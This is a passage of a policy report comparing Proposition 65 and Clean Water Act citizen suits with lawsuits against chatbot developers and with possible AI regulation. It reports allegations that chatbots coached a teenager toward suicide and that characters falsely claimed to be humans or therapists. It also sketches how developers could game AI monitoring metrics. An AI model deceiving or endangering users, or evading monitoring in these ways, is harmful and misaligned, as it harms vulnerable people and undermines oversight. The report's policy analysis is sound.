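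The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment has tried to make the warnings more informative. Since 2018, the standard warning has had to name a chemical. Many companies switched to a short version that didn't have to name one, so new rules require the short version to do so too, with a transition period until 2028.

### Substitutes

A company can avoid the duty to warn by switching to a chemical that isn't on the list, even if the replacement is no safer. Between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, the median level of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in can linings and receipt paper, fell by 15 per cent. The level of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that California had not yet listed, rose by 20 per cent. California has since listed bisphenol S for reproductive harm, and Steptoe reports that companies that switched to it now face lawsuits over it.

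Listing whole families of related chemicals would help, but it would include some that may be harmless. Some Proposition 65 settlements limit which substitutes a company may use, which is more precise but binds only that company.

### Where the settlement money goes

Lawyers' fees and costs made up 73 per cent of private settlement money in 2013, or $12.7 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Questionable Benefits of California's Prop 65 Reform* (2014). Even if the remaining 27 per cent had all been penalties, private enforcers, who keep a quarter of penalties, would have received less than 7 per cent of the total as their share. Fees are therefore a much stronger incentive to sue than the penalty share that the law's critics usually mention. Total settlements passed $25 million in 2017, Chemical Watch reports.

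These sums are small for a state of California's size, but they exclude what companies spend on tests, labels and their own lawyers. One handbook puts total compliance spending at perhaps $1 billion, but Polsky and Schwarzman point out that this figure has no source. They don't offer a better estimate, and without one nobody can say whether the law is worth its cost.

The legislature has made two main attempts to discourage weak cases. Since 2002, private enforcers who sue over a missing warning have needed a certificate of merit stating that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and thinks the case is reasonable. They must send the evidence to the attorney general, who since 2018 has had to write to both sides if he thinks the case has no merit. The certificate filters out suits without a laboratory result, but it does little to stop suits over exposures that are real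 though trivial.

In May 2013 Governor Jerry Brown called for an end to "frivolous shakedown lawsuits". That year the legislature gave businesses such as bars, restaurants and car parks 14 days to fix certain missing warnings, for example about alcohol or exhaust fumes, and pay a flat $500 penalty. This cure period doesn't cover missing warnings about lead in a handbag, for instance. Many of the businesses it does cover are small and can do nothing about the exposure except put up a sign. A sign is also easy to check, so a short cure period does little harm in these cases.

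### Warnings that courts won't allow

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, particularly when the science is in dispute. In 2020 a federal court blocked the cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, although a state court had upheld the chemical's listing two years earlier. In 2025 federal courts ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide in food and titanium dioxide in cosmetics, according to Steptoe. California had listed both based on animal studies, and the judges found that the warnings would mislead consumers about the risk to humans.

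Legislators may reasonably want to act on animal studies before enough people fall ill to settle whether a chemical causes cancer, but a warning that the chemical is "known" to cause cancer then overstates the evidence. Where courts have blocked the warning, the chemical stays on the list, but companies have no label to avoid and so lose their main reason to reformulate their products.

### Could an AI law work the same way?

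The reversed burden of proof would suit AI, where companies know far more than the state does. With the burden reversed, a New York City employer that used scoring software would need an audit unless it could prove that the score carried little weight. It could no longer decide privately that it was exempt. The requirement for an expert's certificate before suing and an official list of hazards that other governments could borrow would also carry over to AI.

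Frontier AI has no agreed risk threshold like Proposition 65's "one extra cancer in 100,000", which is crude but which a toxicologist can calculate with. No regulator has an equivalent number for how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon. California's frontier AI law leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds, so a developer that had to prove it was below its threshold could choose one that was easy to meet. If a legislature instead required proof that a model was simply "safe", no developer could provide it, and they would all publish the same warning, much as Californian car parks do.

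There is also no cheap test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model. Anyone can buy a handbag and send a piece to a laboratory, and two competent laboratories should roughly agree on how much lead it contains. Testing a model takes specialists and computing time, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A private enforcer would also need access to models that a company uses only internally.

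A warning label would put less pressure on an AI developer than on a handbag maker. A shopper who rejects a handbag with lead in it protects herself, but rejecting a model that could help terrorists makes her no safer if the terrorists keep using it, so she has less reason to care about the label. Developers could also challenge the warning in court, because experts disagree about these risks at least as much as they do about acrylamide.

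Proposition 65's approach fits narrower harms better. For hiring software, regulators already use the four-fifths rule of thumb, and an employer can calculate its ratios from its own records at little cost. A legislature could require any employer using such software to warn applicants that it may disadvantage some groups, unless the employer proves that every group's ratio is at least 0.8. Few employers would want to print that warning in a job advertisement. Outsiders would still need a way to find out which employers use the software, and the ratios would have to be based on the people an employer interviews, not just those who score above the median.

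## Private lawsuits against chatbot developers

Proposition 65 lets private enforcers sue over products they never bought, whereas most people suing chatbot developers say that a chatbot harmed them or caused a relative's death. They rely mainly on long-established product liability and negligence law, so their cases test what private suits can achieve without a statute written for AI.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that offers AI characters, most of them created by users. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google. She later told a Senate subcommittee that the app had no way to notify an adult when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian,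 sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to end his life.

### What changed, and when

Both companies changed their products after these suits, but press coverage, official inquiries and new bills arrived at about the same time.

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | National press coverage | Character.AI adds a pop-up with a suicide hotline and promises a more restricted model for minors |
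| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | National press coverage | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls |
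| October 2025 | | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Settlements between several families, including Garcia's, and Character.AI and Google become public | Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
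| February 2026 | A judge coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI | | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits |

The suits very likely prompted the first announcements. Each company announced new safety measures on the day the family sued, eight months after Sewell's death in one case and four months after Adam's in the other. It is harder to tell whether the companies feared the legal claim or the newspaper stories, since the filing produced both.

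Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was a much bigger step, because it removed the app's main feature for a group of users. The company announced the ban a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling in her favour, but only seven weeks after the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information and a day after senators introduced their bill. The announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators.

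Meta is a rough comparison. Its chatbots had drawn criticism mainly from journalists and officials, after Reuters published internal guidelines that permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to them in January 2026. The press and regulators can apparently bring about similar changes without a prominent wrongful death suit. But litigation may also have influenced Meta, which was awaiting trial over its social networks and whose lawyers had probably read the ruling in Garcia's case.

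OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is also weak evidence that the suits had an effect. The company first withdrew the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, and brought it back when users complained. The suits probably explain the timing of the companies' actions better than their extent.

### Do the safeguards work?

Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025, after it introduced its model for teenagers. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. The researchers were trying to provoke such interactions, so an ordinary child would probably have had fewer, but the safeguards did not stop a determined user.

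OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Soon after the launch, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in minutes by signing out and opening a new account. When he tested the alerts, one took about a day to arrive.

Both tests came before Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's age estimates, which address some of these weaknesses. Repeating the Character.AI test with the same script would show whether the later changes made a difference.

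Even perfect parental controls would not protect many of the people in these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' list of five deaths, in which the users were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, who would need safeguards in the model itself.

### The legal routes

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let Garcia pursue nearly all her claims. A judge deciding whether claims can proceed assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was dangerous.

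| Route | What the plaintiff has to show | Garcia's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful | The app did not confirm ages, let users exclude indecent content or offer a way to report problems, and its characters mimicked human mannerisms |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the harm | She would have kept Sewell off the app |
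| Negligence | The company had a duty of care and breached it | The company released the app despite knowing the risks |
| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair practice caused a loss | Characters insisted that they were real people, and some claimed to be therapists |

Wrongful death law lets relatives recover for their own losses on grounds such as product liability, which the Raines rely on. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

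Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, so the judge in Garcia's case separated the app's design from the "ideas or expressions within the app" and allowed product liability claims only over the design. That distinction may influence what companies fix. A developer can reduce its legal risk by adding an age check or a reporting button, which a jury can easily understand, without improving the model's answers to a suicidal user.

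Eric Goldman, a law professor, called the distinction nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). He argued that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does, and that its design is a form of expression. He also thought the First Amendment barred the government from requiring online age checks. That last point has weakened since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

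### Speech and platform immunity

Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its characters wrote. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She wanted a better explanation of why words generated by a language model express anything. Goldman replied that stringing words together is the definition of speech. He has the stronger argument on that point, but a court would still have to decide whether the company is liable for the harm. The parties settled before any appeal, so whether the output is speech remains unresolved.

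Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over content that someone else provided. A social network can use it as a defense when sued over a user's dangerous post. A chatbot developer has a weaker defense because its own model writes the reply, though authorship is less clear on Character.AI, where another user may have written the character's personality.

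### Proving the cause

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

The design could have contributed even if both facts are true. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that it more likely than not did, and statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 10,000 vulnerable users would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 14 in 10,000 do with it. The product causes four of every 14 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death is 29 per cent. If families had only these figures as evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for the four deaths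 per 10,000 users that its product caused.

Chat records can fill that gap. If a family finds messages in which a chatbot discouraged a child from talking to his parents, they have evidence about his death in particular. The records can also help the company, as OpenAI's defence shows.

### Arbitration and the need for an injury

Terms of service often require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration has no jury, the proceedings are usually confidential, and each user generally has to bring a claim alone. In April 2025 a federal judge in Texas sent parents' claims against Character.AI to arbitration, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). This delayed one minor's claims by six months, until they returned to court because an arbitrator had decided that the arbitration clause didn't cover them (Mealey's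 *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)).

Children can often cancel their contracts, and Garcia disavowed any that Sewell had made. Adult users can't cancel theirs because of their age. A bystander who never opened an account usually hasn't agreed to any contract, so a developer will find it harder to send her claim to arbitration.

Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. A bereaved family easily meets this requirement, but a parent whose child used an unsafe chatbot and came to no harm does not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The plaintiffs in that case may find it harder to show how the children were injured.

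Many of the other suits are in California's state courts, which have put them under one judge. That judge can decide shared questions once, but the first cases move more slowly. When Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination in February 2026, he said the cases should pause until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In July, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still planning how to proceed. About two dozen suits could become 50 or more and take years to resolve, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

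### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, lets injured users sue. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

As enacted, SB 243 requires an operator to say that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

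Under SB 243, a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can seek a court order, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Illinois biometric law is broader because it lets people sue without any loss beyond the violation itself. If an app omitted one break reminder for each of 20,000 teenagers, the Illinois approach would put $20 million at stake. The minimum damages under SB 243 would be $10,000 if only ten of the teenagers could show that the omission injured them.

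The injury requirement should prevent most suits over trivial paperwork violations, but it also removes most of the penalty for ignoring the paperwork. The duty concerning suicide requires an operator to maintain a protocol, so a family whose child died despite one would have to argue that the protocol was too ineffective to count as one. The family would probably do better suing for negligence, which SB 243 still allows. The special duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out users' ages.

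Product changes are hard to attribute to SB 243. Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's parental controls came before the act took effect, although Character.AI may have been preparing for it. The suits over ChatGPT have also relied on older law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death among the claims in two cases over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

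### What discovery brings out

Scholz's argument that private suits uncover information depends on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records. In 1999 the lawyer Robert Bilott sued the chemical company DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, and through discovery he obtained more than 100,000 pages of records. They included evidence that DuPont had not given to the Environmental Protection Agency about the dangers of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Bilott sent the evidence to the agency in 2001. The agency accused DuPont of withholding information in 2004, and the company settled for $16.5 million in 2005.

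Garcia's suit also produced evidence, but less of it became public. Garcia testified that through the case she learned of further messages Sewell had sent in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

The settlement ended the case before trial, on terms the parties have not published. Outsiders don't know whether the company promised anything beyond money, or what its internal records show about the safeguards it considered. A family has good reasons to accept such a deal, including privacy and the risk of losing. But other developers learn little from a private payment about which designs are unsafe, and regulators can't read documents that stay sealed. A legislature could let plaintiffs' lawyers give the attorney general evidence of a continuing danger despite a confidentiality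 order.

### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company named potential litigation liabilities as one cause, but they were probably not the main one. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that the company spent $75.8 million on computing and staff in the first eight months of 2026. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even eight record months would have brought in $42.4 million.

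The bankruptcy illustrates on a small scale Shavell's point that liability deters less when a company cannot pay for the harm. Character.AI reported winning bids of just over $52 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). If ten families won $10 million each, and their claims ranked equally with $50 million of other debts, they would receive about 35 cents on the dollar before the costs of the bankruptcy. They could not easily pursue the new owner for the rest, because Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)).

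Plaintiffs can sue a richer company tied to the developer. Weeks before Garcia sued, Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The Florida judge let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding Character.AI. The risk of such liability gives large suppliers a reason to check what their customers build. Goldman warned that it could also lead them to stop supplying models to other developers.

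State attorneys general have used Character.AI's bankruptcy to seek safety conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which dozens of them told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. A draft sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set for user data, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Under the deal announced in December, however, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

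### Harm without a plaintiff

These suits work best for an identifiable person who has already suffered a serious injury. A judge can sometimes act before such an injury occurs. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her obtained a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep his account locked (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But she could name the person who threatened her and describe what he had already done.

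Private lawsuits are harder to bring when harm is spread thinly across many users. If a chatbot's bad tax advice cost 10 million people $20 each, the losses would total $200 million, but no single user would hire a lawyer, and an arbitration clause could stop them from suing together. Public enforcers can bring such a case without finding a badly injured user. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 complained of poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking as well as violence and suicide. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suit Rob Bonta filed for California in November is also about that testing.

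A risk that has not yet caused harm usually gives nobody a claim for damages. If a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help people make biological weapons, everyone bears a little of the risk, but nobody can show an injury, so the developer has little to fear from a private suit. If the model then contributes to an attack, the victims could have claims worth far more than the company, which may be unable to pay them.

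## The Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets people sue over a violation that harms, or may harm, an interest of theirs, such as their use of a river. Someone who fishes downstream of a factory can therefore sue over its violations without showing that the pollution made her ill or cost her money. She often needs little help from scientists, because the factory has usually reported the violation itself.

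Congress let citizens sue partly because it doubted that officials would. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, recounts Senator Philip Hart's complaint that federal authorities had strong legal remedies for the pollution of Lake Superior all along, while the public had none.

### A limit and a monthly report

A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit. As the Justice Department's *Simkins Industries, Inc., Petitioner v. Sierra Club* explains, the permit typically sets numerical limits as daily and monthly averages, and requires the factory to measure its own discharge and report the results. The reports are generally public, and courts accept them as evidence. Liability is strict, so a plant that exceeds its limit has broken the law even if its managers were careful.

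A company might try to avoid incriminating itself by reporting nothing. Simkins Industries, which ran a paper mill in Maryland, failed to file reports for 977 days. The environmental group Sierra Club sued, and the judge ordered the company to pay $977,000, or $1,000 a day. The maximum was $10,000 a day. The group did not have to prove what was in the water. Unlike a missing audit in New York City, a missing report under the Clean Water Act is among the easiest violations to prove.

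### From a reading to a settlement

Suppose a paper mill's permit allows a monthly average of 1,000 kilograms a day of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses as it decays. The mill reports daily averages of 1,250 kilograms for January, 1,180 for February and 1,300 for March. In April, a volunteer at a local river group looks up the reports and compares them with the permit.

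On 1 May the group's lawyer sends a notice to the mill, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section, the group must then wait 60 days, except for a few kinds of violation, such as breaches of toxic pollutant standards. If the state or the EPA takes the mill to court first and pursues the case diligently, the group can't start its own suit, though it has a right to join a government case in federal court. Otherwise it can sue in July.

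The mill's own reports provide most of the evidence against it. Some courts count a monthly average over the limit as a violation on every day of that month, so the mill would have 90 violations by the end of March. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation that applied to Simkins, it could owe $900,000, and the maximum is higher today. At the rate Simkins actually paid, it would owe $90,000.

To settle, the mill agrees to build a $600,000 treatment basin, pay $50,000 to the US Treasury, spend $80,000 on restoring the river and cover $60,000 of the group's legal costs. The federal government gets 45 days to review the agreement before a judge can approve it.

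The river group can't keep any of the penalty. Supporters of the act had proposed giving citizens a share, but Congress left that out. Citizens therefore don't get the bounty that led Landes and Posner to predict too much private enforcement, although lawyers can still earn fees. Gardner argues that restoration projects partly replace the bounty, because environmental groups often oversee the work.

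The settlement may still be too small to deter the mill. If the mill put off building the basin for two years and earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, it gained $126,000 from the delay. The settlement costs it $190,000 on top of the basin, so delay is profitable unless the chance of being sued is above 66 per cent. The violation will almost certainly appear in the public record, but somebody still has to sue.

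### How a polluter can cure

Gwaltney of Smithfield, a Virginia meat packer, repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. It then installed new equipment, and its last reported violation came in May 1984. Environmental groups sued the next month.

In *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuous or intermittent, meaning that the polluter is reasonably likely to pollute again. The Court relied on the act's wording, which allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation", and on the rule that citizens must notify the polluter before suing. It reasoned that notice gives the polluter a chance to comply and make the suit unnecessary, and would serve no purpose if citizens could sue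 over violations that had already ended.

Together, the notice rule and *Gwaltney* in effect give polluters a right to cure. If the paper mill's only problem is a broken pump, it can exceed its limit for months, wait for the notice letter, replace the pump in three weeks and owe the river group nothing. Waiting is then cheaper than complying early, as it is under the cure periods in state privacy laws.

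This right protects the mill less than a privacy law's cure period would, because the EPA can still seek penalties for past violations. A mill that needs a new treatment basin probably can't build one in 60 days, so it has a reason to start before it receives notice of a violation. The mill would also find it hard to fake a cure. TicketNetwork could repeatedly tell Connecticut that it had fixed its privacy notice when it hadn't, but the mill's next monthly reports will show whether its discharge is below 1,000 kilograms.

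The mill also can't count on avoiding a penalty by complying after the group sues. According to the Justice Department's *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, Laidlaw violated its permit both before and after citizen groups sued, but stopped before the final judgment. The trial judge saw no need for an injunction but imposed a penalty, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Laidlaw's late compliance did not automatically end the case.

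Laidlaw had also tried to use the rule on government prosecution to block the suit. After receiving the groups' notice, it asked South Carolina to sue it, and Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint. They settled for $100,000 just before the 60 days ran out. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizens continue. Another judge might have deferred to the state, since the legal scholar Jeffrey Miller found courts divided between following the plain wording of such rules and deferring to the government's choices as prosecutor.

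### One fine and the mills nearby

The best evidence that enforcement changes what water polluters do concerns regulators' fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. There were 423 recorded violations of limits on biochemical oxygen demand or suspended solids, but regulators imposed only 24 fines for them. The fines averaged $48,000, so the expected fine was about $2,700 per violation.

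Although the fines were small for paper mills, Shimshack and Ward estimate that one fine reduced the chance of a violation across the whole state by about 64 per cent in the following year and 27 per cent in the year after that. If a state has 20 mills, each with a 2 per cent chance of a violation every month, it would average 4.8 violations a year without a fine and 1.7 in the year after one.

The fined mill improved barely more than its neighbours. Shimshack and Ward think managers are unsure how strict their regulator is and revise their guess when they see it fine someone. A fine may also bring bad publicity or damage a company's relationship with the regulator, which would help explain why such small fines worked.

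To reach these figures, Shimshack and Ward mainly compared each mill with itself over time, adjusting for the season, mill size and the state of the industry. They then used their statistical model to predict how often mills would have violated their limits without a particular fine. A much cruder comparison gave a similar result, with violation rates 62 per cent lower in years after a fine than in other years.

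The tendency of bad spells to end on their own probably does not explain why mills improved after fines. In these data, bad months clustered for no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that regulators who were being strict also put pressure on mills in ways the data do not record. Because there were only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities, the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

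Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. Many resemble the cure letters that state privacy offices send, although a paper mill that has dealt with its regulator for decades probably learns less from a letter than a small company that has never heard of the law. Extra inspections reduced violations, but less than extra fines did, and the effect faded after a year.

### When citizens sue, officials fine less

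Citizen suits could add to public enforcement or replace it. Comparing places with many suits to places with few would not show which they do, because citizens may sue where pollution is worst or where officials are passive.

*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) uses "judicial instruments" to try to isolate the effect of citizen suits on regulators. These are features of the courts that affect how often citizens sue but don't otherwise affect regulators. If citizens sue more often where the courts are friendlier to such suits, and regulators also behave differently there, the suits are the likely reason. Langpap and Shimshack found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions.

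The method fails if courts influence regulators directly, which is possible because regulators also go to court. But a judge sympathetic to environmental groups should make regulators more willing to seek penalties, so such influence would not easily explain why officials sought fewer.

Some displacement may be sensible, since a state that leaves one mill to a river group can pursue another. But in Shimshack and Ward's study, most of the deterrence came from the regulator's reputation for fining. That reputation could fade if officials fine less because citizens are suing, and it is unclear whether a penalty won by a river group deters neighbouring mills as much.

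### Where citizens sue

Citizen suits against polluters are rarer than the debate about them suggests. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) used Justice Department records of environmental suits from 2001 to 2016 and found that only 18 per cent were enforcement actions against private parties. Most of the others challenged governments. About 19,000 facilities had Clean Water Act permits. In those 16 years, citizens filed 170 suits against private parties under the Act, while state and federal officials took about 10,500 enforcement actions.

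The true number of suits may be considerably higher. Gardner thinks the Justice Department's records miss many cases, so he matched notices from the EPA's files to court records. Of the 2,907 notices in his main analysis, which covers about ten years, 1,108 led to a suit, which is still only about 110 suits a year. His figures may also include suits against public bodies such as city sewage works, which would explain part of the gap.

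More than 60 per cent of the notices never became suits. Some polluters probably complied or settled, and some groups may have run out of money or evidence, but the notices don't show which happened in each case. The plaintiffs won or obtained a settlement in about half of the cases that reached court.

The few groups that sent at least 50 notices over ten years account for more than a third of all notices, and they have to choose their cases. Gardner quotes Sierra Club papers showing that the club turned down otherwise strong cases because they were "simply too far away" from its headquarters in San Francisco. California and Washington had more citizen enforcement than their pollution would predict, while Indiana, Louisiana and the Carolinas had little despite some of the highest discharges. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun likewise found that suits cluster in states that already have strong environmental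 programmes.

Citizens fill some of the gaps that officials leave. Gardner found that in places with many environmental groups, the groups send somewhat more notices of intent to sue when the EPA has identified fewer violations. But experienced groups are more likely to follow a notice with a suit where the EPA imposes more penalties. A suit costs much more than a notice, and it is probably easier to win when officials have already gathered evidence.

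Citizens may therefore struggle to replace a federal agency that does less, although whether the EPA is doing less is disputed. EPA (2026) reported that it had concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that the agency counted 8,300 inspections, the second-highest total in eight years. But *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, found that the EPA launched fewer civil court cases in 2025 than under any other administration in 20 years, and that it inspected fewer facilities than in 2024 for every type of pollution, including water.

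The EPA and its critics measured different things. The EPA's fiscal year began in October 2024, more than three months before Donald Trump returned to office, and a case concluded in 2025 may have started years earlier. The critics compared 21 January to 30 November in each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*. The number of new cases and inspections is a better guide to what polluters should expect next.

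States handle much of the enforcement, and some are cutting back too. In Florida, where most waterways fail water quality standards, regulators have taken fewer enforcement actions amid record staffing cuts, as Shaw (2026) reports in *Most Florida Waterways Fail Water Quality Standards as Enforcement Lags*.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The volunteer, the judge and the researchers all rely on figures from the mill itself. To check whether mills lied, Shimshack and Ward looked for higher reported pollution in months when an inspector was present. The difference was small and statistically insignificant. Employees also have good reason to be truthful, since they can go to prison for intentional misreporting. But the test would miss a mill that polluted less while the inspector was on site, and managers could prepare for a visit because inspectors had to discuss their plans with them beforehand.

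Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found behaviour of this kind under the Clean Air Act. To save money, many monitoring sites measured fine particles on only one day in six, following a calendar that the EPA published in advance. In satellite data from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

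The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, but there was almost no gap when its air had been good. There was also no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired. Even if every ground reading was accurate, together the readings made the air look cleaner than it was.

Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions, because the EPA uses these readings to judge whole counties rather than individual factories. On monitored days, cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less. A later study, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), examined whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected bad air. It tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with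 suspicious clusters.

These studies concern air pollution and local governments, so they don't show that paper mills manipulate their water reports. But a mill that chooses which days to sample has a similar opportunity. Measuring more often is an obvious remedy, but it costs more. Zou cites EPA estimates from 1993 that daily monitoring cost $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily monitoring would have cost about $12 million more a year.

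### Which AI duties could be numbers?

The river group's volunteer can spot a violation because experts have already done the difficult work of setting a limit in kilograms on the mill's waste and specifying how to measure it. She also needs the reports to be public, because otherwise she would have to take her own samples from the mill's pipe. If she had to prove negligence, she would need an engineer, and if the court could not award legal fees, she might not find a lawyer.

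Some of an AI developer's duties could take a similar form:

| Duty | What the developer could report | How it could look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders test a model before release | Hours of testing, and the date testing ended | Hire inexperienced testers |
| Monitor AI agents used inside the company | Percentage of agents' working hours covered by monitoring | Switch on a monitor that misses most problems |
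| Detect losses of control quickly | Number of incidents, and hours until staff noticed each one | Look for fewer incidents |
| Fix security flaws that expose model weights | Days taken to fix each serious flaw | Classify flaws as minor |
| Keep the risk of a catastrophe low | No agreed measure | |

A legislature could set limits for the first four and require a named executive to sign the figures. For example, if OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor a set percentage of hours, California would have less to argue about. The company could publish only whether it met the limit and keep confidential any details that would help an attacker. Outsiders would then have to trust its answer or rely on someone with access to check it.

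The incident count is the riskiest measure to use as a limit, because a penalty for each loss of control would favor developers that monitor less and so detect fewer incidents. Water permits address this problem by specifying how a mill must sample its waste. An AI law would likewise have to specify how developers monitor their agents, and the method would have to be updated as the technology changes.

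The numbers in the table are also less directly tied to harm than a water permit's limit. BOD discharged into a river removes oxygen from the water, so a mill that meets its limit has reduced the pollution itself. An hour of testing improves safety only if the testers find a problem and the developer fixes it. A developer could meet every numerical limit and still release a dangerous model, so these limits are more useful as minimum requirements than as proof of safety.

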